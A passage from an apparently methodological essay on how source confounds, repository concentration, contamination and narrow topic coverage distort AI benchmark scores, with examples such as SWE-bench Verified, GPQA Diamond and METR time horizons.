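$$a_{\text{source}} = \sum_j s_j \max(r_j,\, 1-r_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the share of items from source $j$ and $r_j$ is the share of that source's claims that are supported. Anyone with the answer key can calculate this without running a model. It is 50% if every journal has as many supported as unsupported claims. The further it rises above that, the less a high score says about whether a model reads the papers.

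A model can exploit a link between an item's source and its correct answer only if it has learned that link, for example by training on other items from the same collection. A general-purpose language model that has never seen the benchmark has less opportunity to do this, though it might still guess that claims from a prestigious journal hold up.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. From the image alone, a classifier could tell Mount Sinai X-rays from National Institutes of Health ones with more than 99.9% accuracy.

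A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in images from two institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on further images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the images from the two institutions only by each institution's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

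That drop could mean the Indiana images were harder, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which the two institutions differed only in pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on images from the two institutions. When one rate was ten times the other, the score on images from the two institutions rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The link between institution and diagnosis had therefore inflated the score.

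The ISOT corpus, a standard resource for training fake-news detectors, has the same flaw in a more extreme form. All 21,417 of its genuine articles come from Reuters, and the other 23,481 come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a classifier on the articles' subject labels alone, and it made no errors because no label occurs in both groups. Verma then removed the subject labels, the agency's name and 6,251 duplicate articles. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 words with the most weight still left it at 0.926, so the difference in house style runs through the whole text and simple cleaning can't remove it.

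Classifiers trained on this corpus did little better than guessing on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. LIAR consists of short statements instead of articles, so the change of publisher is probably not the only reason for the low scores.

Some marks of a source are invisible to a human reader. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examines ten collections of scientific text that developers use to test whether software can tell human from machine writing. In three of them, the human texts are arXiv abstracts that kept the line breaks of their original files, about 76 characters apart, while most of the machine-written texts have no line breaks. On one of the three, checking only whether a text contains a double space gives the right answer 99% of the time.

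They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each of the three. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was at least 0.995 on further texts from the same collection. On four other collections that lack this formatting difference it scored 0.333, which is what a detector gets by giving the same answer every time. When they removed the formatting before training, the score on the arXiv collections fell by 0.225, but the average on the four others rose to 0.652. DeBERTa, a similar model, discards line breaks when it converts text to tokens, so it could not use the formatting and scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv collections. The gap between the two models' scores there mostly reflects whether their tokenizers keep line breaks.

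Some detectors also work on text from other sources. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes detectors for mathematical writing and tests them on four outside collections, including peer reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. A version that reads plain text scored at least 0.997 out of 1 on three of the four collections and 0.823 on the fourth.

Test builders can also remove the cue by design. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026) describes a claim-checking contest with 1,633 claims from 180 papers in three fields. The organisers pair every claim with evidence that supports it and a counterpart that doesn't. Every claim is therefore "supported" exactly half the time, so a system can't infer the answer from the claim's wording or journal alone. However, the organisers altered tables and figures to produce the counterparts, and those edits could introduce new cues.

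### Selection, house style and labelling rules

A source can change a score through editing, even if the model doesn't use information about where items come from. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers with their professionally edited versions, so the content and the author stayed the same while the style changed. Thirteen detectors of AI text wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of the human-written texts, depending on the detector. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others. If a journal's copy editors make similar changes, its house style could help one detector and hurt another, and no single correction would fix both.

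Access also limits which items a test can include. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether cited works support the statements that cite them. It cannot retrieve about 42% of citations, because the works are behind paywalls or lack identifiers. Its accuracy can be measured only on the rest, which cannot show whether paywalled papers are easier or harder to check. Conferences also differ in what they release. According to *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), NeurIPS released only some of its submissions, and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, often released none. A test of software that predicts acceptance needs rejected papers, so its developers may have to use whichever ones someone chose to release.

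Annotators may also follow different rules. One of the public datasets used to evaluate the citation tool labels oversimplified citations "refuted", the same label it gives to citations that contradict the cited work. The tool often labels oversimplified citations as partially supported, which the dataset marks as wrong. Suppose that a tenth of a journal's claims oversimplify the cited paper, and that Model A calls all of them supported. If the journal's annotators label those claims unsupported, A scores ten points lower than if they label them supported, even though its verdicts are the same.

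### One source for a whole topic

All 100 social-science claims in the invented benchmark come from one journal, and Model A gets 50% of them right. Write $t_k$ for its typical accuracy on topic $k$ and $u_j$ for the number of points by which journal $j$ differs from what is typical for its topic. The benchmark then shows only the sum:

$$t_{\text{soc}} + u_j = 50.$$

Social science may be hard for A and the journal typical, or A may be right about 70% of the time on social science and this journal may be 20 points harder than most. For the publisher with 60% social science, A's estimated accuracy would be 64% in the first case and 76% in the second. If the journal is instead unusually easy and A's typical accuracy on social science is 35%, the estimate is 55%.

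Source and topic are confounded (they vary together) in these data, so no calculation can separate their effects. Adding claims from several other social-science journals would solve the problem. Adding claims from a journal that publishes several fields would also help, because the compilers could compare A's accuracy on its social-science and biomedical claims while the editors and format stay the same. They would still have to assume that the journal affects both fields equally.

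Verma's audit shows how a classifier trained on a confounded corpus can pass one test and fail another. To see whether the classifier depended on topic, Verma trained it on political news and tested it on other subjects. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Much of the drop came from a change in the proportion of fake articles, because F1 was 0.94 once Verma restored the original proportion. But the genuine articles in both the training and test sets still came from Reuters, so changing the topic left the classifier's main clue, the source, in place. The classifier failed almost completely only when tested on LIAR.

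Comparisons between collections have the same problem. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors from 30 measurable features of writing, such as sentence counts and vocabulary size. The features that mattered most were very different in two benchmarks. Most of the human texts in one come from fiction and from writers who were disguising their style, while those in the other come from sites such as Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv. The benchmarks differ in both genre and collection method, so either could be responsible. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) evaluates AI-written reviews at the conference ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*. A difference between those two could likewise come from the field, the review format or the reviewers.

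### Holding out whole sources

When evaluators divide a collection at random into training and test sets, every source usually ends up in both. A model can then learn patterns specific to a source during training and use them to score higher on the test. Evaluators can instead assign each source entirely to training or to testing. With ten journals, for example, they train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this until each journal has been the test set once. The gap between this result and the random-split result measures how much the model depends on having seen the source.

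Datasets for detecting unreliable news often label articles by the reliability of the website they came from, so a model can do well by memorising which sites are unreliable. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy of every model they tried fell by more than 10% when no site appeared in both training and test data.

Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models to predict from an anonymised paper whether a conference accepted it. One set of papers came from submissions to ICLR, and the other from machine-learning papers on arXiv, which they rebuilt in the format of various conferences. Half the papers in each test set were accepted ones, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the model versions that read images of the pages.

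| Training papers | Tested on ICLR papers | Tested on arXiv papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 from ICLR | 68.3% | 64.2% |
| 25,000 from arXiv | 59.8% | 71.5% |
| 83,000 from arXiv | 60.7% | 77.5% |

Scores are best compared within a column, where the test papers are the same and differences in difficulty between the sources don't affect the comparison. With equal amounts of training data, models trained on the other source scored 8.5 points lower on ICLR papers and 7.3 points lower on arXiv papers than models trained on the same source as the test papers. More than tripling the number of arXiv training papers added six points on arXiv and less than one on ICLR. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, with no special training for the task, scored 65.6% on the ICLR papers, higher than the models trained on arXiv.

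Differences in labeling account for some of the gap. ICLR publishes its rejections, but arXiv has no record of them, so Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template and never appeared in that conference's proceedings. Some of those papers may never have been submitted. Results also varied by conference within the arXiv set. The model was right on almost 90% of AAAI papers, while two leading general-purpose models were close to chance. Konan and colleagues ruled out paper length as the explanation, but this difference could still reflect something about how they collected the AAAI papers, which only a model trained on the collection could have learned.

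A drop on a new source doesn't always mean that the model has learned nothing useful. The version that reads plain text and trained on ICLR papers was 66.0% accurate on ICLR and 59.5% on arXiv, yet its AUC was 0.72 on both. It ranked the arXiv papers as well as the ICLR ones but set the bar in the wrong place, accepting only 18.5% of them when the true share was half. A user could correct that with a modest number of labelled papers from the new source. (A model trained on arXiv papers did rank them better, with an AUC of 0.79, so the bar was not the whole problem.)

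Other work on peer review found better transfer. *GraphReview* (2026) tested a system for ranking papers by quality, using 500 papers from ICML 2025 and 500 from ICLR 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median accepted poster ranked 0.386 above the median rejected paper at ICML and 0.433 above it at ICLR. The two conferences cover much the same field, so this is an easier test than applying the system to a journal or another discipline. Ranking papers is also easier than making yes-or-no decisions about them, because it doesn't require a threshold.

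Testing a detector on held-out sources from the same collection can miss problems, because those sources share whatever the compilers did to the whole collection. Testing on a different collection can miss them too if the two are related. Six of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections descend from one earlier dataset, so a detector trained on the arXiv abstracts in one of the six and tested on those in another would see text with similar line breaks and score well. Checking for such marks in advance doesn't replace testing on other collections. How easily surface features separated human from machine text in a collection did not predict how badly detectors trained on it would do elsewhere, though ten collections are too few to settle the matter.

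The groups may also overlap. *Towards Automatic Evolution Tree Generation from Citation Graphs* (2026) holds out one of eleven subject areas at a time to test a tool that maps how research ideas descend from one another. Any two areas shared at most three papers, or 8.6% of the smaller area. This rules out most direct duplication, but papers in different areas can still be very similar.

In the invented benchmark, holding out the social-science journal also removes the whole topic, so a poor result there could be due to the journal, the subject or both. Ten journals give only ten held-out results, which is a small basis for predicting the result on an eleventh.

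Holding out a journal is hardest with general-purpose language models. An evaluator can keep the journal out of the data used to fine-tune a model or adjust its prompts, but not out of the web text its developer trained it on years earlier. Nobody fitted Model A to the benchmark's claims, so leaving out a journal only removes some items from its average score. A's training data may still have included that journal's papers, but it would not have included a publisher's unpublished manuscripts.

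### SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks have the same problem. The clearest example is SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies long used to advertise their coding models. It gives an agent a real bug report or change request from an open-source project and grades its solution with the project's own tests. Its 500 tasks come from 12 Python repositories. The web framework Django supplies 231 tasks (46%), the mathematics library SymPy supplies 75, and the web framework Flask supplies one. By the concentration measure used for journals above, this is equivalent to about four repositories supplying equal numbers of tasks.

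An agent that solves 60% of the Django tasks and 40% of the others scores 49%. It would score 42% if each repository had equal weight. Both scores are valid, but a company whose code is very different from a web framework has little reason to prefer the 49% figure.

Qiu found that only about 3% of the variance on SWE-bench lies between repositories, so Django's share might matter less than it seems. But that figure describes differences among the benchmark's 12 repositories, all popular, long-established public projects, and is no guide to how they differ from a company's private code.

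Popularity matters because models were trained on these projects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the name of a task and a few fragments of its description, then checked whether they could supply details they had not been shown. Each model showed clear evidence of prior exposure to more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall parts of the actual solution or its tests for more than 18%.

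They then disguised the repositories by rewording the bug reports, giving files and functions plausible new names, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, all without changing what the code does. Success fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT 5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. It fell by 14.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but they ran that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Changing the names had the largest effect, and rewording the bug reports had very little. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps to reach a solution in the original repository and 217 to reach the same solution in the disguised one.

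The disguise might make tasks harder, for instance because invented names are less informative. In a check on 110 tasks newer than the model, GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This is only weak evidence that familiarity explains the drop on the older tasks. The model solved 19 of the 110 tasks, so losing a quarter of them, similar to its loss on SWE-bench Verified, would have meant only about five fewer.

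Developers can exclude the benchmark's repositories from any further training they do themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-at-Scale* when they trained a model to insert realistic bugs into working code. They used 13,407 past fixes from 688 repositories and excluded every repository in SWE-bench Verified. But they started from Qwen3.5-9B, an existing model whose original training data they did not control.

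They also compared four models on SWE-bench Verified and on DeepSWE, a set of tasks designed by human experts. The models solved 69.6% to 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified and 24.3% to 63.4% of DeepSWE, and each scored at least 30 points lower on DeepSWE. DeepSWE differs from the older test in difficulty as well as in its sources, so the change of repositories can't explain the whole drop. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. GPT-5.4-mini solved 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified in this study and 46.8% in the one with disguised repositories, although both used the same simple agent program with the same limit on steps.

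OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it on 23 February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, lists OpenAI's reasons: some tests reject correct solutions over details the task never mentions, others check for behaviour the task never asks for, and models may have seen the tasks in training. These reasons do not include the dominance of Django in the benchmark.

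Its successors draw on more repositories. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, but most companies report scores on the public part, which has 731 tasks from only 11. SWE-bench-Live, which adds new tasks over time, started with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. Using more repositories makes a score less dependent on any one project but doesn't fix faulty tests. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, found about 30% of its tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation.

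### A narrow sample that did no harm

A narrow choice of sources does not always inflate a result. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to record whether each of 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 shared its code, used public data, described its hardware and so on. They had refined the prompts on 400 papers that earlier researchers had labelled by hand, all from two of the conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and from the years 2013, 2014 and 2016.

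They therefore had good reason to worry that the prompts would work less well on later papers and other conferences. To check, they drew 160 papers at random from all 56,800 and labelled them by hand. Most conferences' shares of the sample were within three percentage points of their shares of the full set. ICML and IJCAI were each about four points short, and papers from before 2020 were somewhat overrepresented.

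| What the model had to determine | F1, 400 papers for tuning | F1, 160 random papers | Accuracy, 400 papers for tuning | Accuracy, 160 random papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical or theoretical | 88.7% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Author from industry | 92.2% | 95.0% | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Pseudocode | 90.4% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| Open code | 81.8% | 92.9% | 97.2% | 93.1% |
| Open datasets | 81.2% | 96.3% | 80.8% | 94.4% |
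| Dataset splits | 83.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Hardware | 86.8% | 96.4% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Software versions | 78.3% | 81.3% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| Experiment setup | 78.8% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 80.0% |

F1 rose on eight of the nine questions and fell by two points on the other. The rise is surprising because Coakley and colleagues had kept only questions on which the model reached an F1 of 75% on the first 400 papers, and selecting questions by their results usually makes the first scores look better than later ones. They suggest that the early papers were an unrepresentative sample and that adjusting prompts, without changing the model itself, leaves little room to overfit. The task may also have helped, since the model mostly had to find explicit statements, such as a link to code, which look much the same at every conference.

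The rise in F1 overstates the improvement, however, because F1 depends on how common positive cases are. Only 29 of the first 400 papers shared their code, compared with 74 of the 160 random ones. Accuracy at identifying whether a paper shared its code fell from 97.2% to 93.1%. In the random sample, the model wrongly reported open code for 9 of the 86 papers without it. At that error rate, F1 on the first 400 papers, few of which shared code, would have been roughly 60%, well below the 81.8% the model actually reached. Accuracy also fell by two to three points on industry authorship and dataset splits, though with 160 papers changes that small could easily be chance.

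Overall, the prompts worked as well on the full collection as on the narrow one, and a random sample from the full collection was the right way to test this. The sample represents main-track papers at five AI conferences. Coakley and colleagues left out journals for lack of time, so they did not test whether the same prompts would work on a biology journal, where authors describe data and methods differently.

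## Topics: what a test covers compared with what its name promises

Prompts that work well on AI papers may work badly on biology papers, and a test set that contains only AI papers can't show whether they do. A test's topic coverage is the range of topics its items come from and the number of items on each. Coverage can fall short in three ways, and the invented benchmark has all three problems.

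A test may omit a topic entirely. None of the 1,000 claims are about law or chemistry, so a publisher in those fields has only the wide bounds that apply to uncovered cases.

A test may cover a topic with too few claims to measure performance on it. Model A's 50% on social science comes from 100 claims, so the margin of error is about 10 points even if the claims are independent. If only a dozen of them concern economics, the margin for economics is about 28 points.

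A label may be broader than the items under it. "Scientific claims" suggests all of science, and "reasoning" suggests legal argument as well as algebra. Counting the items per topic reveals missing topics and topics with few items, but somebody has to read the items to find labels that are too broad, because the count relies on those labels.

### What three broad tests contain

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Tests of general knowledge and reasoning were the second most popular kind, and about three quarters of the announcements highlighted at least one of the top five.

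| Test | Share of questions by subject |
| --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, other 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Mathematics and physics 11% each; chemistry and law 9% each; engineering 8%; business, economics, health and psychology 7% each; biology 6%; philosophy 4%; computer science and history 3% each; other 8% |

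Baack and colleagues conclude that such tests are presented as measuring knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly cover science, engineering and mathematics. How far this is true depends on how the tests are weighted. These subjects make up about 42% of the questions in all five tests combined, but most of those questions come from the three largest tests, and GPQA Diamond contributes very few. If each test counts equally, as it does in an announcement that gives one score per test, the share is about 62%. Developers also highlight many separate mathematics contests. Baack and colleagues list ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks of any kind as testing mathematics, although one of the ten, GPQA Diamond, has no mathematics questions in their own breakdown.

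Only about 20 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a well-known test, are about biology. If a model answers 90% of them correctly, its biology score has a margin of error of about 13 points, and a single question changes that score by 5 points. The total score mostly measures physics and chemistry, so it is weak evidence for a drug company that wants to know how well a model handles biology.

A test can also have enough questions on a topic but unreliable answers to them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that directly conflict with peer-reviewed evidence. In the announcements that Baack and colleagues collected, more than 60% of the mentions of the test came after that report.

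The topics counted as "science" vary between evaluations. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) builds its science category from all of GPQA Diamond, 200 school-level questions from ARC-Challenge, and 210 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, including some on computer science and engineering. It treats mathematics as a separate category. Baack and colleagues count mathematics and geography as science, but not engineering. A model that is unusually good at mathematics would therefore look better at science under Baack and colleagues' definition.

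Developers relabel whole tests as well. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems that its creators describe as a test of coding ability, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". GPQA's creators wanted it for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers even experts struggle to check, but developers now mostly cite it as a measure of knowledge or reasoning.

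The mix of subjects also affects the total score. NIST estimated how difficult each GPQA Diamond question was for 22 leading models and found the chemistry questions harder than those in physics and biology. A model that scored 10 points lower on chemistry than on the other two subjects would lose 4.7 points from its total, because chemistry makes up 47% of the test. If chemistry made up 10%, the model would lose one point. The chemists who wrote questions may have written harder ones, so NIST's result doesn't show that chemistry in general is harder for these models. The writers' own difficulty ratings can't settle this, because they were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

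### Can any test measure general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a position paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that the problem is more fundamental than a poor choice of subjects. Its title refers to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The paper criticises benchmarks that researchers treat as milestones towards flexible, general AI, such as ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs and GLUE for understanding language.

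Raji and colleagues argue that the compilers of a "general" benchmark usually take tasks that are available and easy to score, without a theory of which tasks make up vision or language understanding, so nobody can say what is missing. They also argue that any dataset, however large, comes from particular people, places and purposes. Once a field accepts a score as a measure of general progress, they argue, researchers compete to raise it, neglect what it leaves out, and cite it to justify uses that nobody tested. Raji and colleagues recommend keeping benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and evaluating systems in other ways, including audits, tests of particular behaviours and close analysis of errors.

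The argument about tasks is the strongest of these, as the weighted-average formula helps to show. A publisher can estimate each topic's share of its own claims, but "everything" has no list of topics, so it has no shares to estimate. Adding subjects to a test widens its coverage, but nobody can tell how much closer that brings it to measuring general ability.

A narrow test can still rank models on topics it doesn't cover if models that are good at one topic tend to be good at the others. Some recent results fit this pattern. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with seven others. GPQA Diamond, which is nine tenths physics and chemistry, puts the eight models in the same order as Humanity's Last Exam, which is two fifths mathematics. CritPt, a test of research-level physics, orders only 3 of the 28 pairs of models differently. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found that most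 tests within mathematics also ranked models in similar orders.

The exact match between the two orders is partly luck, because three of the eight models are within 0.6 points of one another on GPQA Diamond, which is about one question. The scores don't carry over, since the same models get 87% to 94% on GPQA Diamond, 27% to 47% on Humanity's Last Exam and 3% to 23% on CritPt. Someone choosing between these models for technical questions could use any of the three tests, but none would show whether the winner is good enough for a given job. All three are also sets of difficult written questions, mostly scientific. The matching orders are therefore evidence against the claim that narrow tests predict nothing beyond themselves, but they don't justify the word "general", which would need evidence from tasks that look nothing like an exam.

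### Different tests of "the same" skill

A user could also ignore the labels and search for items that resemble the intended use. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this across about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes the use in ordinary words, and one language model turns the description into example questions. The tool then finds the items closest to those questions, and another model removes any that are clearly off topic.

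They used it to compare coverage within a single skill. For each of 20 broad skills, they varied one detail at a time, such as the programming language in "write a function in ...", and had a language model judge how many of the returned items were relevant.

| Programming language | Relevant share of returned items |
| --- | --- |
| Python | 87% |
| C++ | 74% |
| Rust | 48% |
| JavaScript | 35% |
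| Java | 29% |
| Go | 10% |

"Coding" in these collections thus means mostly Python and C++, so a company that writes its software in Go would find little evidence about its own work. Stories showed a milder version of the same pattern, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. These figures describe the 70,000 items in the tool and would change with a different set of benchmarks. A simple keyword search gave similar results, so the gaps don't come from the tool's search method.

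Diddee and colleagues then checked whether different tests of one skill rank models alike. For skills that already have a dedicated test, they scored eight models on that test and on the items the tool had found elsewhere. Rankings from small tests differ by chance, so the team also measured how closely random subsets of the dedicated test matched the whole test, and looked for larger differences than that. For some skills the rankings differed little beyond chance, but for others the order partly reversed. On questions about Hinduism, models near the top on a multiple-choice test fell almost to the bottom when they had to choose the best continuation of a passage.

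By reading the items, they found three causes:

1. The format or scoring rule differed, as in the Hinduism example.
2. The tests meant different things by the same word. One "puzzle" item asks the model to count coloured objects on a desk, and another asks for help with a first crossword.
3. One test asked for a skill in isolation and another in context. Writing a short program is a different task from discussing an algorithm with a job interviewer.

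Part of the disagreement probably comes from loose matching. Human judges rated the relevance of the items for these skills at 0.58 on average, while the model judge rated it at 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 means partially relevant. Diddee and colleagues dropped the skills that fell below 0.5, but partially relevant items remained. A passage from a how-to article on studying ancient Hinduism is a poor test of knowledge about Hindu gods, but a user who relied on topic labels alone would have treated the two as interchangeable.

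### Coverage of actual work

There is no standard list of every topic a general test should cover, so some researchers borrow one from labour statistics. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, breaks occupations down into tasks, skills and work activities. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to 1,016 occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Far fewer involve management or legal work, although people do much of both on computers. This imbalance is a defect only if a benchmark's name promises broader coverage. A benchmark full of programming tasks suits a software company.

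*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 benchmarks to O*NET's 41 general work activities. Twenty-four activities had at least one benchmark, and the other 17, all physical or managerial, had none. Even the 24 may overstate the coverage, because an activity can count as covered when its tests contain almost none of the work. "Assisting and caring for others" has 21 benchmarks, but only two, both versions of the medical test HealthBench, obviously involve helping a person. Nine others are versions of MMLU, five are versions of MMMU, a test of university subjects that uses images, and one is WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. "Developing objectives and strategies" has two benchmarks, one of which is the bar exam for American lawyers.

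Counting activities also treats them all as equally important. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) instead calculates, for each skill, what proportion of the people in occupations that use it do tasks that the test represents. *Working with AI* (2025) sorts real conversations between people and language models by O*NET work activity. Weights based on conversations suit an evaluator who wants to know how well a model serves its current users. But they would understate work for which people don't yet use a model, perhaps because it does that work badly. A company considering AI for such work would need weights based on its own tasks.

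### How much one system varies between topics

Thin or missing topics matter because a model's performance can vary widely between topics. An early experiment with ChatGPT shows such variation even within one field. Researchers who write a systematic review, a structured summary of all the studies on a question, first screen hundreds or thousands of articles for relevance. Syriani, David and Kumar (2023), in *Assessing the Ability of ChatGPT to Screen Articles for Systematic Reviews*, gave GPT-3.5 the titles and abstracts from five reviews and compared its choices with those of the human reviewers. Recall is the share of relevant articles that the model kept, and precision is the share of the articles it kept that were relevant. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what the precision would have been if 10% of the articles in every review had been relevant.

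| Topic of the review | Articles | Relevant | Recall | Precision | Precision at 10% relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning for software engineering | 1,089 | 9% | 82% | 20% | 23% |
| Combining domain-specific modelling languages | 2,683 | 6% | 87% | 13% | 22% |
| Collaborative modelling | 875 | 7% | 95% | 11% | 16% |
| Modelling on mobile devices | 292 | 19% | 33% | 51% | 34% |
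| Modelling of cyber-physical systems | 205 | 52% | 74% | 66% | 17% |

Precision ranged from 11% to 66% across the reviews, mostly because their shares of relevant articles differed. If every review had the same share, precision would range from 16% to 34%, and the review with the highest precision would drop to second lowest. A precision figure from one review therefore can't be applied to another with a different share of relevant articles, even if the model classifies both equally well.

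Recall doesn't depend on that share, and it varied too. The model kept 54 of the 57 relevant articles on collaborative modelling but only 18 of the 55 on mobile devices. Syriani and colleagues suspect that the mobile review was ambiguous, because its human reviewers had at first disagreed about 53% of the articles. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since simple classifiers trained on part of the same review found 58% to 68% of the relevant articles. However, the classifiers had learned from the reviewers' own decisions, while ChatGPT had only a short description of the topic. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so these figures don't show what current models would find. But all five reviews belong to software engineering, and an evaluator who had tested only the collaborative modelling review might have reported that ChatGPT finds 95% of the relevant articles "in software engineering".

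Larger gaps appear between fields. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, records how long human experts take over each task and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and warned there that horizons would probably differ in fields such as research mathematics, computational biology and law.

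METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. For the leading models of early 2025, programming, mathematics contests and science questions gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved operating a graphical interface or a website. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes for software might therefore manage only a minute or two of this kind of work. Poor tools may be one reason. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks wouldn't explain the short horizons on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure.

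Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, so METR described them as about two years behind. Horizons for self-driving cars grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. The measure did not work for questions about videos, because longer videos were hardly more difficult than short ones. These comparisons are rough, because for several benchmarks METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. But that assumption alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 times or more. The gap also matters to the argument about general ability, since agents that do similarly well on programming, mathematics and science questions can do far worse at a task that is nothing like an exam. METR noted that its nine benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations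 in the United States.

The choice of tasks can change results even within one field. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated time horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of these changes are within the uncertainty, although the new GPT-4 figure is just outside its old interval. METR attributes the faster trend to new tasks that probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and concludes that it needs to define more clearly which distribution of tasks it wants to measure. On its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that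 length, much as GPQA Diamond has few biology questions.

### How finely to cut topics

Narrower topics match a user's cases better, but each one has fewer items, so its score is less precise. The earlier split of social science into experiments and interview studies was worth making for the publisher that mostly checks claims about interview studies. A's true accuracy on that publisher's social science claims was 38%. The unsplit score of 50% is 12 points too high, with a standard error of about 5 points. The split score is centred on 38% with a standard error of 5.3 points, so splitting removes the 12-point error and barely reduces precision.

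The opposite happens with physics, where A gets 80% of 300 claims right. Suppose the compilers divide them into 15 subfields of 20 claims each. The standard error for each subfield is about 9 points, so even if A is equally good at all 15, its best and worst scores will typically be about 30 points apart. A reader of the table would see strengths and weaknesses that don't exist.

Whether a finer cut helps depends on the size of the real difference. Let $\delta$ be the gap between a subfield's true accuracy and that of the whole topic, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single mark, and $n$ and $N$ the numbers of items in the subfield and the topic. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$ for the subfield's own score and $\delta^2+\sigma^2/N$ for the topic's score, so the subfield's own score is the better estimate only if

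$$\delta^2 > \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

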